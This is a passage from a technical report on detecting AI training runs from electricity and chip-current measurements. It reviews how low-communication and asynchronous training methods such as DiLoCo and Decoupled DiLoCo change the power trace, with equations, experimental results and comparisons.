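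The 98.2% also can't be assumed to hold for an electricity meter, because power is only one of the nine counters. Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with a smart plug's readings on one desktop computer. For ordinary workloads, the plug showed 76 watts for the rest of the machine plus about 0.97 watts for each watt the chip reported. They didn't try to classify anything from the plug's readings.

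### Classification from power alone

The evidence that AI work can be classified by power use alone is strongest for measurements taken close to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a physical probe to measure the current in an H200 chip's supply cables, without relying on readings from the chip itself. The probe measures at 10 megahertz, so it captures far more detail than a building meter could. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, cite the method's accuracy at separating training from inference and non-AI work as 97%.

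*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar equipment for a narrower task, comparing a trace with what the operator has declared and with earlier recordings of permitted work. The probe responds only to changes faster than 34 cycles a second, so it misses the average draw and the slow swing of a training step, although bursts of fast activity could still mark where a step begins and ends. These methods need a probe on the chip, so covering every chip at a large site would take a great many probes. Public data for power-only tests is also growing. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides labelled power traces from chips doing fine-tuning and inference.

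At the building meter, Kimpson and colleagues look only for the frequency at which the training step repeats. This is harder to find than a fixed frequency because step length drifts during a real run, for instance when an overheating chip slows the whole run. They borrowed a method from sonar that follows a faint tone as its frequency changes.

The method cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in every frame. It then looks for a path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about. The score of the best path is

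V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_{j−1}| ]

N is the number of frames, and k_j is the frequency chosen in frame j, counted in steps of 1/16 Hz. L is the logarithm of the ratio of that frequency's strength to the frame's median strength. The second sum penalizes changes in frequency between frames. Training should score high because one strong frequency persists from frame to frame. Inference can make power fluctuate just as much, but in Kimpson and colleagues' model the fluctuation is spread over many frequencies, so no smooth path through the frames stays on strong frequencies. An example of inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

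They had no recordings from a real site, so they simulated one by adding the drift to Ko and Zhu's model of training power. The method had to tell whether the site's main job was training or inference. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of windows, it detected every training run when the drift was moderate and 96% when it was extreme. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs without drift but only 59% when the frequency drifted by about 0.1 Hz.

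This requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Such a meter is cheap compared with a probe on every chip, but it is faster than much of the monitoring in use. Meta's rack monitoring, for example, takes readings too rarely and averages them over too long a period. False alarms would also add up, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. A false-alarm rate of 1% per window would mean about three a day at every monitored site, unless the inspector judges many windows together.

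The main uncertainty left by the simulation is how real inference behaves. Kimpson and colleagues modelled the generation of answers as noise with no steady frequency, because a server keeps adding and removing requests. They deliberately made the noise strong, but they chose its strength themselves. If some real services have a steady rhythm, they would trigger the alarm, as would any other load that cycles about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself, and they limit it to synchronous training.

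## Training with rare synchronization: local steps and DiLoCo

Exchanging gradients takes up a small part of each training step inside a data centre with fast cables, but over a slower connection between buildings or cities it can take longer than the computing. Engineers developed low-communication training to reduce this delay, and the change in the power trace is a side effect.

### The bandwidth problem

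Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and each value in the gradient takes 2 bytes. The gradient is then 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, and takes 16 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If the chips compute for 5 seconds per step and then wait for the transfer, they are idle for 16 of every 21 seconds. If they exchange results only once every 100 steps, the transfer averages 0.16 seconds per step, and the idle share falls to about 3%.

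These figures don't include the overhead of the exchange. In a ring all-reduce, where the sites pass pieces of the data around a circle, each of C sites sends 2(C − 1)/C times the size of the gradient. With three sites, this adds a third to the figures.

On a very slow link, workers have to send less data in each exchange as well as exchange less often. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three sites, a 1 Gbit/s link and 100 billion parameters at 4 bytes each. One exchange moves 533 GB and takes 1.18 hours. At one second per step, 500 steps of training take just over 8 minutes, so chips that exchanged results once every 500 steps would still spend most of their time waiting.

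### From local SGD to DiLoCo

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic training step, without running averages of past gradients. In local SGD, each worker takes H of these steps by itself, and only then do the workers average their parameters. If worker k starts from the shared parameters θ, its parameters after H steps are

θ_k = θ − η · (g_k,1 + g_k,2 + … + g_k,H)

Here η is the step size and g_k,h is the gradient that worker k computes at its h-th step. With H = 1, the average of all the θ_k equals the result of an ordinary synchronous step. With a larger H, the workers compute their later gradients at different parameter values, so the average no longer matches the result of synchronous training. It can still be a good model if the workers haven't moved too far apart, and most research on these methods concerns how far apart they can move before the average stops being a good model.

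*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to McMahan and colleagues, who used it in 2017 to train models on mobile phones without collecting the phones' data. Stich later studied it as a way to limit communication. Other researchers replaced simple averaging with a second optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into updates) that acts on the workers' average change.

In 2021 Ortiz and colleagues tested local SGD at scale on image recognition and found that it lost accuracy with only 8 steps between exchanges, with 16 or more workers, or without an initial period of synchronous training. The DiLoCo team at Google DeepMind then tried a different pair of optimizers on language models, with hundreds of steps between exchanges.

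### The DiLoCo algorithm

Each round t of DiLoCo begins with one shared set of parameters, θ_t. All K workers copy it and take H inner steps, each on its own portion of the data. The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for language models, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set a separate step size for each parameter. At the end of the round, each worker calculates how far it has moved, and the workers average the results:

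Δ_k = θ_t − θ_k

Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_K) / K

Since Δ_k is the old position minus the new one, it points uphill, as a gradient does, and researchers call Δ the outer gradient. The outer step then uses Δ to update the shared model with Nesterov momentum:

v_t = μ · v_(t−1) + Δ

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − γ · (Δ + μ · v_t)

The momentum v starts at zero and adds up past outer gradients, whose weight shrinks by the factor μ every round. Douillard and colleagues settled on μ = 0.9 and an outer step size of γ = 0.7, so the first outer step moves the model by 1.33Δ. If every later round produced the same Δ, the movement per round would grow towards γ/(1 − μ), or seven times Δ. Movement builds up over rounds that agree in direction and mostly cancels out when the direction keeps changing. Setting μ = 0 and γ = 1 gives the plain average of the workers' parameters, which performed poorly in Douillard and colleagues'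 tests.

The workers never exchange AdamW's running averages. Sharing them would have tripled the traffic without a significant improvement.

DiLoCo still keeps its workers in a form of lockstep, because none can begin a new round until the exchange is over. The faster workers therefore wait for the slowest, but once every H steps rather than at every step. A later design, Decoupled DiLoCo, removes the need for this wait.

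### What rare exchanges cost in quality

For their main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They trained one copy for 24,000 steps, then gave it to eight workers, which each trained for another 64,000 steps and exchanged results every 500 steps, only 128 times in total. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronous training with the same amount of data and computation. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

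A third approach used the same amount of computation to make eight times as many updates in sequence. It took eight times as long and reached 14.72. So DiLoCo did better than the usual way of using eight workers, but it improved the model less per operation than slow, sequential training.

Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 steps raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Increasing the number of workers from eight to 64 used eight times as much computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

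These models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025, presented at NeurIPS) tested whether DiLoCo still works well as models grow. The researchers tuned DiLoCo and synchronous training separately at seven model sizes up to 2.4 billion parameters, with DiLoCo synchronizing every 30 steps. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the loss and the best settings for larger models, and used the predicted settings to train models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the loss for synchronous training and the percentage by which DiLoCo's loss was higher or lower.

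| Parameters | Synchronous loss | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

DiLoCo with a single worker does better than synchronous training at every model size, even though there are no other workers to exchange results with. The outer momentum evidently helps by itself, which partly hides how much splitting the run hurts performance. At 10 billion parameters, two workers did as well as one, and four did about 0.5% worse.

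Charles and colleagues emphasise that DiLoCo improves relative to synchronous training as models grow. The figures clearly support this up to 2.4 billion parameters, but beyond that size the gap for four workers stopped shrinking. The fitted formulas predict that four-worker DiLoCo will overtake synchronous training at roughly 4 billion parameters, yet it was still behind at 10 billion. Small errors in the formulas could move the crossing point a long way, so this isn't strong evidence against the trend, but it is a reason for caution about much larger models. The results for the interval between exchanges are more encouraging. In separate tests with intervals of up to 300 steps, longer intervals raised the loss, but less so for larger models.

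Loss falls very slowly as computation increases, so even a gap of 0.3% matters. According to the same formulas, closing it would take about 6% more computation if the data grows in proportion to the model. Closing the gap of 1.1% for eight workers would take over 20% more.

All of this evidence comes from training runs far below the legal compute thresholds. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the 10-billion-parameter run on 200 billion tokens used about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The EU's threshold is about 800 times higher than that.

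### Hiding the exchange behind the training

DiLoCo workers send less data in total, but they still send the whole model in one burst while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changes this in three ways.

Streaming DiLoCo first divides the model into fragments of three layers each. Workers still exchange each fragment every H steps, but they exchange different fragments at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, they exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, which cuts peak demand on the network to an eighth.

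The second change lets the chips keep training while a fragment is in transit. A worker sends its difference for the fragment, takes another τ steps, and then receives the average. It applies the outer step to the last shared version of the fragment and blends the result with its own newer version:

θ_new = a · θ_local + (1 − a) · θ_outer

With a = 0.5, both versions count equally. In a model of 500 million parameters, an overlap of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend at most 5 steps and used 1 in their main experiments.

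Finally, they compressed each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits, with no visible loss of quality. For a model of one billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens, the three changes together reduced traffic from 4,418 terabytes to 11. Both methods reached a loss of 2.45. A simulation suggested that the chips could spend 95% of their time computing with a link of 1 to 5 Gbit/s, while synchronous training would need 100 to 300 Gbit/s, depending on model size. The simulation covered only the links between sites, not delays inside them.

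The overlap may depend on splitting the model into fragments. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports using a 5-step overlap on an unsplit 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training became unstable and failed after about 900 steps, or after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo experiments. The overlap also saved little time on slow links, because five steps cover only a small part of a long exchange.

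#### A 107-billion-parameter model on a slow link

Qi and colleagues took overlap further with DiLoCoX, which gives each exchange a whole round of training to finish, so the workers apply each average one round late. The method also compresses the outer gradient and spreads the model's layers over several machines, because no single chip could hold the whole model. They tested it on a 107-billion-parameter model with 160 NVIDIA A800 chips, using software to limit the links between workers to 1 Gbit/s. The first interval between exchanges was 125 steps.

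| Version | Tokens per second | Loss after 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full DiLoCoX | 3,728 | 4.20 |
| Without overlap | 2,197 | 4.15 |
| Without adaptive compression | 1,168 | 4.02 |
| Synchronous training | 10.4 | 3.90 |

The main result, a 357-fold speed-up, is relative to synchronous training over the same slow link, which no developer would choose. Training in a data centre with fast cables would be a much stronger baseline. Qi and colleagues describe the drop in quality as negligible, but a loss of 4.20 instead of 3.90 means about 35% higher perplexity, a far bigger gap than Charles and colleagues found. The run was also short, at 4,000 steps, so it is better evidence of speed and early progress than of the quality of a finished model. It does show that engineers can run the method on a model of this size, and that training with overlap but without fragments does not necessarily collapse.

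### Letting the interval vary

Most versions of DiLoCo keep H fixed. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLoCo*, published in September, adjust it during the run. The inner step size normally shrinks as training goes on, so the workers drift apart more slowly and can go longer between exchanges. After each round, AutoLoCo calculates two quantities:

D = (‖Δ_1‖² + … + ‖Δ_K‖²) / K

C = K · ‖Δ‖² / D

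D measures how far the workers moved (‖Δ_k‖ is the length of worker k's total change). C measures how much of that movement remains after averaging. C equals K if all the workers moved identically, about 1 if their movements were unrelated, and less than 1 if they cancelled each other out. The controller tries a longer interval when both quantities, adjusted for step size, are close to their earlier values, and shortens the interval if they get worse.

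A longer round also needs a different outer step. If a round contains ρ times as much inner training as a standard one, AutoLoCo changes the momentum from μ to μ^ρ, within set limits, and adjusts the outer step size to match. For example, when ρ = 1.5, a momentum of 0.9 becomes about 0.85.

He and colleagues trained a 215-million-parameter model with eight workers for 50,000 steps. DiLoCo made 100 exchanges, one every 500 steps. AutoLoCo made 73, at intervals that lengthened to 750 steps. Its final loss on held-out text was 2.784, compared with 2.802 for DiLoCo and 2.723 for synchronous training. The variable interval did not improve the loss. In a smaller test with four workers, it saved the same number of exchanges, but the loss was slightly worse than DiLoCo's until the researchers added the changes to the outer step.

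### Problems that the loss may not show

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers train it further, for example to answer questions in conversation. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, took a small open-source model of about 550 million parameters through pretraining and these later stages. Pretraining with DiLoCo went smoothly, though the loss stayed higher than in synchronous training. After the later stages, the DiLoCo model scored 24.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, while the synchronous model scored 33.0%. Switching to synchronous training after DiLoCo pretraining gave a score of 24.5%. The researchers concluded that DiLoCo had damaged the model's internal representations in a way that later training couldn't repair.

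The result is worrying but may not be general. They report a gap in pretraining loss of roughly 0.15 to 0.20, several times the 0.045 that Charles and colleagues found for a model of the same size with eight workers. This suggests that poor tuning could explain at least part of the collapse, although Charles and colleagues exchanged results every 30 steps instead of every 100 and used different data.

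Fine-tuning experiments by He and colleagues also suggest that much of DiLoCo's loss in quality comes from tuning. They used eight workers to fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on conversations. On a programming test, the model scored 25.6% after synchronous training, 15.2% after DiLoCo and 22.6% after AutoLoCo, whose better handling of the outer step recovered most of what DiLoCo had lost. But because the model was already pretrained, the experiment can't settle whether pretraining with DiLoCo does lasting damage.

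### What happens to the power trace

The effect on power described here is inferred from the timing of the steps, not measured in a DiLoCo run. The experiments above recorded loss, speed and network traffic.

#### Inside a worker

The chips within a worker still train in lockstep, so a meter covering only that worker should record much the same rhythm in power draw as before, whatever the value of H.

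The number of chips in a worker determines the size of the swing. Suppose a developer divides 100,000 H100s into eight workers of 12,500. Using Chaudhary and colleagues' formula, each worker's power could swing by up to 8.3 MW, compared with 66.7 MW for the whole cluster in lockstep. The machines in the original DiLoCo experiments held only 16 chips, whose combined swing would be a few kilowatts.

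A run split among thousands of tiny workers would have the weakest rhythm in its power draw, but the model's quality would suffer. In the tests, using more than eight workers brought little benefit, and even eight measurably reduced quality. On present evidence, a developer of a very large model would choose a few large workers, each with a strong rhythm.

#### Between workers

In ordinary DiLoCo, all the workers start each round at the same moment, so at first their steps are aligned. Nothing keeps them aligned until the next exchange. A worker whose steps take 1% longer than another's is half a step behind after 50 steps, and the peaks of one then coincide with the troughs of the other. Random variation has a similar effect. If the length of each step varies independently by a fraction s (one standard deviation), the share of the aligned swing that remains after h steps is about

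exp(−2π² · h · s²)

This is the earlier formula for timing offsets, except that the offsets now accumulate from step to step. When s is 1%, 82% of the swing remains after 100 steps and 37% after 500. When s is 3%, 17% remains after 100 steps. If the eight workers above were in the same building, their total swing could start each round at nearly 67 MW and fade towards 24 MW, which is typical for eight workers with unrelated timing. The next exchange would synchronize them again.

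So H affects alignment as well as the number of pauses. The building's power trace would look like one synchronous run with an occasional gap if rounds are short and steps are steady, and more like several smaller runs side by side if rounds are long and steps are less regular.

#### The pause between rounds

If workers take H steps of T seconds each between exchanges, and each exchange takes X seconds, the chips pause once every H·T + X seconds. They spend a fraction X/(H·T + X) of their time waiting. The table shows the results for 5-second steps and a 20-second exchange that doesn't overlap with computation.

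| Steps between exchanges (H) | Time from one pause to the next | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 seconds | 80% |
| 30 | 170 seconds | 12% |
| 100 | 520 seconds | 3.8% |
| 500 | 42 minutes | 0.8% |

Every worker waits at the same time, so the whole run's power drops at once. The drop lasts much longer than the dip at the end of an ordinary step, so slower meters can record it. Even Meta's rack monitoring would record a 20-second pause. If power falls by 80%, that pause lowers the average for a minute that fully contains it by 27%, but lowers a fifteen-minute average by less than 2%. DiLoCo can thus add a slow, regular dip to the power trace while weakening the fast one, though a pause of this length could also be a checkpoint.

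In the AutoLoCo experiments, the ordinary DiLoCo run spent 40.74 minutes synchronizing over 100 exchanges, or about 24 seconds each. The run lasted at least 15 hours, so the exchanges were on average at least nine minutes apart, close to the example in the table. AutoLoCo's exchanges took about 29 seconds each. Its intervals grew from 500 to 750 steps, so its pauses would have become less frequent during the run, and an observer looking for one fixed period could miss them.

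At larger scales, the rounds and the pauses could be longer. Charles and colleagues simulated a model of 405 billion parameters with steps of 26 seconds. With H = 100, a round lasts 43 minutes. Keeping the chips computing 95% of the time requires a link of about 34 Gbit/s in the simulation, and each round then ends with a pause of a little over two minutes.

#### When the exchange overlaps with training

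Overlap can remove the pause. If the chips keep training for τ steps during an exchange, they wait only for the remaining X − τ·T seconds, or not at all if this is negative. In the example with a 20-second exchange, an overlap of one step leaves a 15-second pause, and an overlap of four steps leaves none. Streaming DiLoCo can remove the pause with less overlap. With eight fragments, each exchange takes about 2.5 seconds, which fits within one step.

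The power trace would then show little besides the workers' own cycles. Streaming DiLoCo can also weaken the alignment between workers, because those running at different speeds can receive the same update up to about five steps apart with little harm to the loss. Without the shared pause, the workers also have fewer chances to realign.

On a slow link, chips can still wait a long time even when the exchange overlaps with computing. Qi and colleagues give an example with three sites and no compression, in which a round of training takes about 8 minutes and the exchange takes 71. Even with a full round of overlap, the chips would work for 8 minutes and then wait for about 63, which would be obvious on almost any power meter. In their measurements, the 107-billion-parameter model trained at 2,197 tokens a second without overlap and 3,728 with it. If the computing for each token took the same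 time in both cases, the chips without overlap were waiting at least 41% of the time. A link as slow as the one in the example therefore produces a conspicuous power trace unless the developer both compresses the data and overlaps the exchange with computing.

#### The energy total

Chips draw some power while they wait, so a run with long pauses uses slightly more energy than a synchronous run with the same amount of computation. If a developer trains for longer to make up for lower model quality, energy use rises roughly in proportion to the added computation. Based on figures from Charles and colleagues, the increase is about 6% for four workers and over 20% for eight.

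## Training without lockstep: asynchronous updates and mixed hardware

In ordinary DiLoCo, workers can drift out of sync for hundreds of steps, but the exchange that ends each round realigns them. In asynchronous methods, workers don't wait for each other, so developers can use chips of different speeds in one run and keep training when some fail. As a side effect, nothing keeps the workers' power cycles aligned.

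### Why DiLoCo still waits for its slowest worker

Each new round of DiLoCo needs every worker's changes, so all the workers wait for the slowest. Random variation in step length adds little waiting, because it mostly evens out over a round. If the length of each step varies independently by 3%, the total length of 500 steps varies by only about 0.13%. Lasting differences in speed don't even out, so if one worker always takes 10% longer per step than the other seven, each round takes 10% longer and the other seven are idle for 9% of the time. If a worker breaks down, the others have to stop until it recovers.

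Streaming DiLoCo hides the time it takes to send data, but its workers still have to keep pace with each other, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their paper, which Google released in April, is mainly about hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 150,000 chips has a failure every 3.5 minutes, and a run on 1.2 million chips has one every 26 seconds. In a synchronous run, each failure interrupts every chip. "Elastic" software lets the run continue on the remaining chips, but reorganising it takes tens of seconds, during which nothing trains.

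### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Each worker (the paper's "learner") is a smaller version of an ordinary synchronous job. It has its own chips and share of the data, and it takes one inner step after another without waiting for the other workers. It may contain several copies of the model, which stay identical because they average their gradients at every step.

The workers communicate through a central synchronizer, a program that runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared version of the model. As in Streaming DiLoCo, they exchange the model in fragments. Google used 24 fragments and exchanged each one every 24 steps, so one was due at every step. Each exchange could take up to two steps.

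After every step, a worker sends the synchronizer a short record of how many steps it has taken and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer collects the workers' versions of it, merges them, applies the outer step and sends out the result. Each worker replaces its version of the fragment when the new one arrives. Streaming DiLoCo blends the two versions, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that plain replacement worked best with larger numbers of workers.

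The synchronizer can proceed once a minimum number of workers, the quorum K, have reported. If K equals the total number of workers, the others must again wait for the slowest one. In most of the experiments K was 1, so training could continue as long as at least one worker was running.

A quorum of one has a drawback. If the workers finish their steps at different times, the synchronizer may merge the work of only one of them at a time. It therefore stays open to late arrivals for a short grace window, whose length G has the limit

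G ≤ γ · [τ·T − (Q + S)]

Here T is the length of a training step, τ is the number of steps allowed for the exchange, Q is the time it takes to reach the quorum, S is the time needed to synchronize the fragment, and γ is a safety margin below 1. With five-second steps, a two-step allowance, Q = 1 second and S = 3 seconds, 6 seconds are left. If γ is 0.8, the window can last 4.8 seconds. The workers keep training during the window, so they lose no computing time.

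Faster workers get through more data between exchanges, so the synchronizer gives each contribution a weight:

w = tokens · (tokens / steps)

Suppose worker A processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps, while worker B, at half the speed, processes 12 million in 12 steps. A's weight is then twice B's. If B instead takes 24 steps with batches half the size, A's weight is four times B's, because the second factor gives more weight to workers that process more data per step.

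Google's method also corrects the length of the merged change. Different workers' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so the average of M changes of equal length is only about 1/√M times as long as each one. With plain averaging, the outer step would have to be retuned whenever the number of workers changed. Google's method instead averages the lengths and directions separately and multiplies the results. With 16 workers, this gave clearly better models than plain averaging.

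A worker that stops briefly can resume with its slightly outdated model and catch up through the normal exchanges. A worker that is new or has been down for a long time copies the parameters and AdamW's running averages from a healthy worker. This is three times as much data as the model alone, but the other workers continue training during the transfer.

### What Google tested, and what it simulated

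#### Failures

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated failures at a scale beyond any real cluster. Their actual experiments used on the order of a thousand chips. The table shows "goodput", the share of allocated time that chips spend on useful training steps, assuming each chip fails once a year.

| Simulated chips | Synchronous, not elastic | Synchronous, elastic | 8 workers | 16 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
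| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The main comparison, at 1.2 million chips, is 88% against 58% for elastic training. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), uses a baseline of 27%, for synchronous training without elastic software, which makes the gain look much larger. The researchers chose the number of chips arbitrarily and describe the failure rate as aggressive, so none of these figures is a forecast. At 150,000 chips, closer to the size of today's large clusters, eight workers gain ten percentage points over elastic training.

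The researchers then trained real models while removing and restoring chips according to the simulated failures. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks at the failure rate simulated for 1.2 million chips. Elastic synchronous training averaged 69.7% with the same failures and 70.1% without any. On image benchmarks, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 58.6% with failures, while elastic synchronous training scored 59.4% with failures and 58.7% without. Frequent failures seem to do little harm to the finished model.

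#### Model quality

Without simulated failures, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight workers matched synchronous training on benchmarks for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and for two mixture-of-experts models. In one comparison, according to Douillard, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1% and synchronous training averaged 64.4%.

These results are good, but benchmark averages can miss small differences between models. They can vary by a point or so between similar runs, and they might not show a 0.3% difference in loss, which Charles and colleagues' formulas equate to about 6% more computation. Of these runs, the one that trained the 5-billion-parameter model used the most computation, about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is roughly 1/330 of the EU's threshold.

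Google also gave the 5-billion-parameter models a light version of the training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. Acker and colleagues had found that a DiLoCo model was badly damaged after this stage, but Google's Decoupled DiLoCo model was not. It scored 35.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 23.8% for the synchronous model, and the two were close on programming and multilingual tests. It scored 18.6%, against the synchronous model's 21.4%, on a harder version of MMLU, the general-knowledge test on which Acker and colleagues' model's score had collapsed. A second Decoupled DiLoCo model, trained with simulated failures, scored 28.7% in mathematics, so scores on that test evidently vary a lot between runs. The results are evidence against general, lasting damage from DiLoCo, but they don't rule out a small loss of knowledge.

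#### Two generations of chip in one run

Google tested mixed hardware by running four workers on one generation of its AI chips, called TPUs, and four on another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues identify the chips as v5e and v5p in one place and v6e and v5p in another; Douillard's own account gives v6e and v5p. The slowest workers trailed the fastest by 18%, and the researchers artificially added another 10% variation in speed. They trained a model of 2 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens.

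| Quorum | Grace window | Useful time | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 workers | No | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| 1 worker | No | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| 1 worker | Yes | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Dropping the wait saved 16% of the time but made the model much worse until the researchers added the grace window. Decoupled DiLoCo's good results thus depend on the synchronizer still combining most of the workers' contributions each time, which it does without making the workers stop.

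#### Borrowing spare chips

Because workers can join or leave at any time, a developer can add chips that would otherwise be idle. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this scavenging. They tested it by training a 2-billion-parameter model with four permanent workers and adding more at intervals, in a simulated cycle of day and night. Every run used the same total amount of computation, and the extra workers were available for half of it.

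If extra workers added no overhead, doubling their number for half the computation should cut the training time to 0.5 + 0.5/2, or 75% of the original. Decoupled DiLoCo took 75%. With four times as many workers, it took 62%, which also matches the ideal figure within rounding. Benchmark scores barely changed. Synchronous training took 102% of its original time with twice as many workers and 80% with four times as many, because it had to pause to bring in the new chips and then exchange gradients with them at every step.

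This test doesn't show that Google runs its large training jobs on idle chips. In July, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described using such chips across the company's data centres as research.

#### A real run across four regions

In one experiment with distant sites, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight workers in the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the links between regions carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, a speed that existing connections between data centres can provide.

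The main result is that distance barely slowed Decoupled DiLoCo. Each step took about as long as it did with all eight workers in one data centre, because every exchange finished within a single training step. Synchronous training over the same links was more than ten to twenty times slower, but the researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived, since anyone planning a large synchronous run across regions would reserve more bandwidth. The experiment compared only speed, so the evidence on model quality comes from the other runs.

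### Exchanging with a few neighbours

In gossip methods, workers exchange information in small groups instead of relying on a central synchronizer or averaging over all workers. If the groups keep changing, information from one worker gradually reaches all the others.

Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues (2025), in *NoLoCo*, pair workers at random after each round of inner steps. Each worker i updates its parameters φ_i by adding

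δ_i = α · δ_i,previous − β · Δ_pair − γ · (φ_i − φ_pair)

The first two terms are DiLoCo's momentum and outer gradient, except that Δ_pair is the average for only two workers. The last term pulls worker i towards φ_pair, the average of the pair's parameters, which keeps the copies from drifting apart indefinitely. When a copy of the model spans several machines, NoLoCo mixes the copies further by changing how the machines are grouped at every step, so a machine with the early layers can pass its results to any machine with the next layers.

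In the largest test, with 6.8 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, perplexity on C4 was 16.6 for NoLoCo, 17.3 for DiLoCo and 15.7 for synchronous training. NoLoCo exchanged results every 50 steps and DiLoCo every 100, so their scores aren't fully comparable. On a 100 Mbit/s link, a step with a smaller model took an average of 15 seconds with NoLoCo and 62 with DiLoCo, including the exchanges. At 100 Gbit/s the times were practically equal, so a developer with links that fast would gain little speed from choosing NoLoCo.

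*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* divides the exchange into two parts. The first averages the workers' parameters from the end of the previous round, and it runs in the background, so it has a whole round to finish. The second mixes the latest outer gradients, and the workers have to wait for it. A developer can shorten the wait by mixing only between pairs of workers, or skip the second part.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens with eight workers of one chip each. Synchronous training reached a perplexity of 14.85 and DiLoCo 15.52. The new method reached 15.60 with pairwise mixing and 15.91 with no waiting. In a simulation of 200 Mbit/s links, the chips spent 53% of their time computing with DiLoCo, 66% with pairwise mixing and 100% with no waiting. The new method is still not fully asynchronous, because a worker can get ahead by only up to a round, so one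 that is permanently faster eventually has to wait for the others.

### Does dropping lockstep cost accuracy?

The remark by Choukse and colleagues in August 2025 that asynchronous training worsens accuracy and convergence suggests why large developers had kept to lockstep.

In older asynchronous methods, a worker computes a gradient from its copy of the parameters while other workers are changing the shared version, so the gradient is out of date when it arrives. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this problem because each worker applies its gradients to the same parameters it used to compute them. It combines versions of different ages only when merging.

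The remark no longer holds as a general rule for models of up to 9 billion parameters, at least on Google's benchmarks. But some newer evidence supports it. With a quorum of one and no grace window, Google's mixed-chip model was clearly worse. The gossip methods had perplexities between 5% and 9% above synchronous training in their main large-model tests, though much of that gap comes from DiLoCo itself. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also saw slightly lower performance with 16 workers than with 8, which they think larger models and more data could mitigate.

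Researchers are still studying workers that differ in both speed and data, as in *HeLoCo* (2026). No one has published an asynchronous run near the legal compute thresholds, so a developer who used the method at that scale would risk a very expensive model.

### Adding up the swings of independent workers

None of these experiments recorded electrical power, but the effect of losing alignment follows from how waves add up. Suppose the power of each of N workers rises and falls smoothly at the same frequency f:

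P_k(t) = P_average + (a/2) · cos(2πft + φ_k)

The swing from trough to peak is a, and the phase φ_k is the point of the cycle that worker k has reached. The total is again a smooth wave, and its swing A satisfies

A² = a² · [N + 2 · Σ cos(φ_j − φ_k)]

where the sum covers every pair of workers once. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If all the workers are aligned, every cosine is 1, the bracket equals N², and the swing is N·a. If the phases are random and independent, the cosines are as often negative as positive and average zero. The bracket then averages N, so a typical swing is √N·a. Kimpson and colleagues use the same square-root rule for independent copies of a model that are answering users' requests.

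If eight workers each draw 10 MW on average and swing by 3 MW, their combined load averages 80 MW and swings by 24 MW when they are aligned. Random phases reduce the typical swing by almost two-thirds, to 3 × √8, or about 8.5 MW, without changing the average load.

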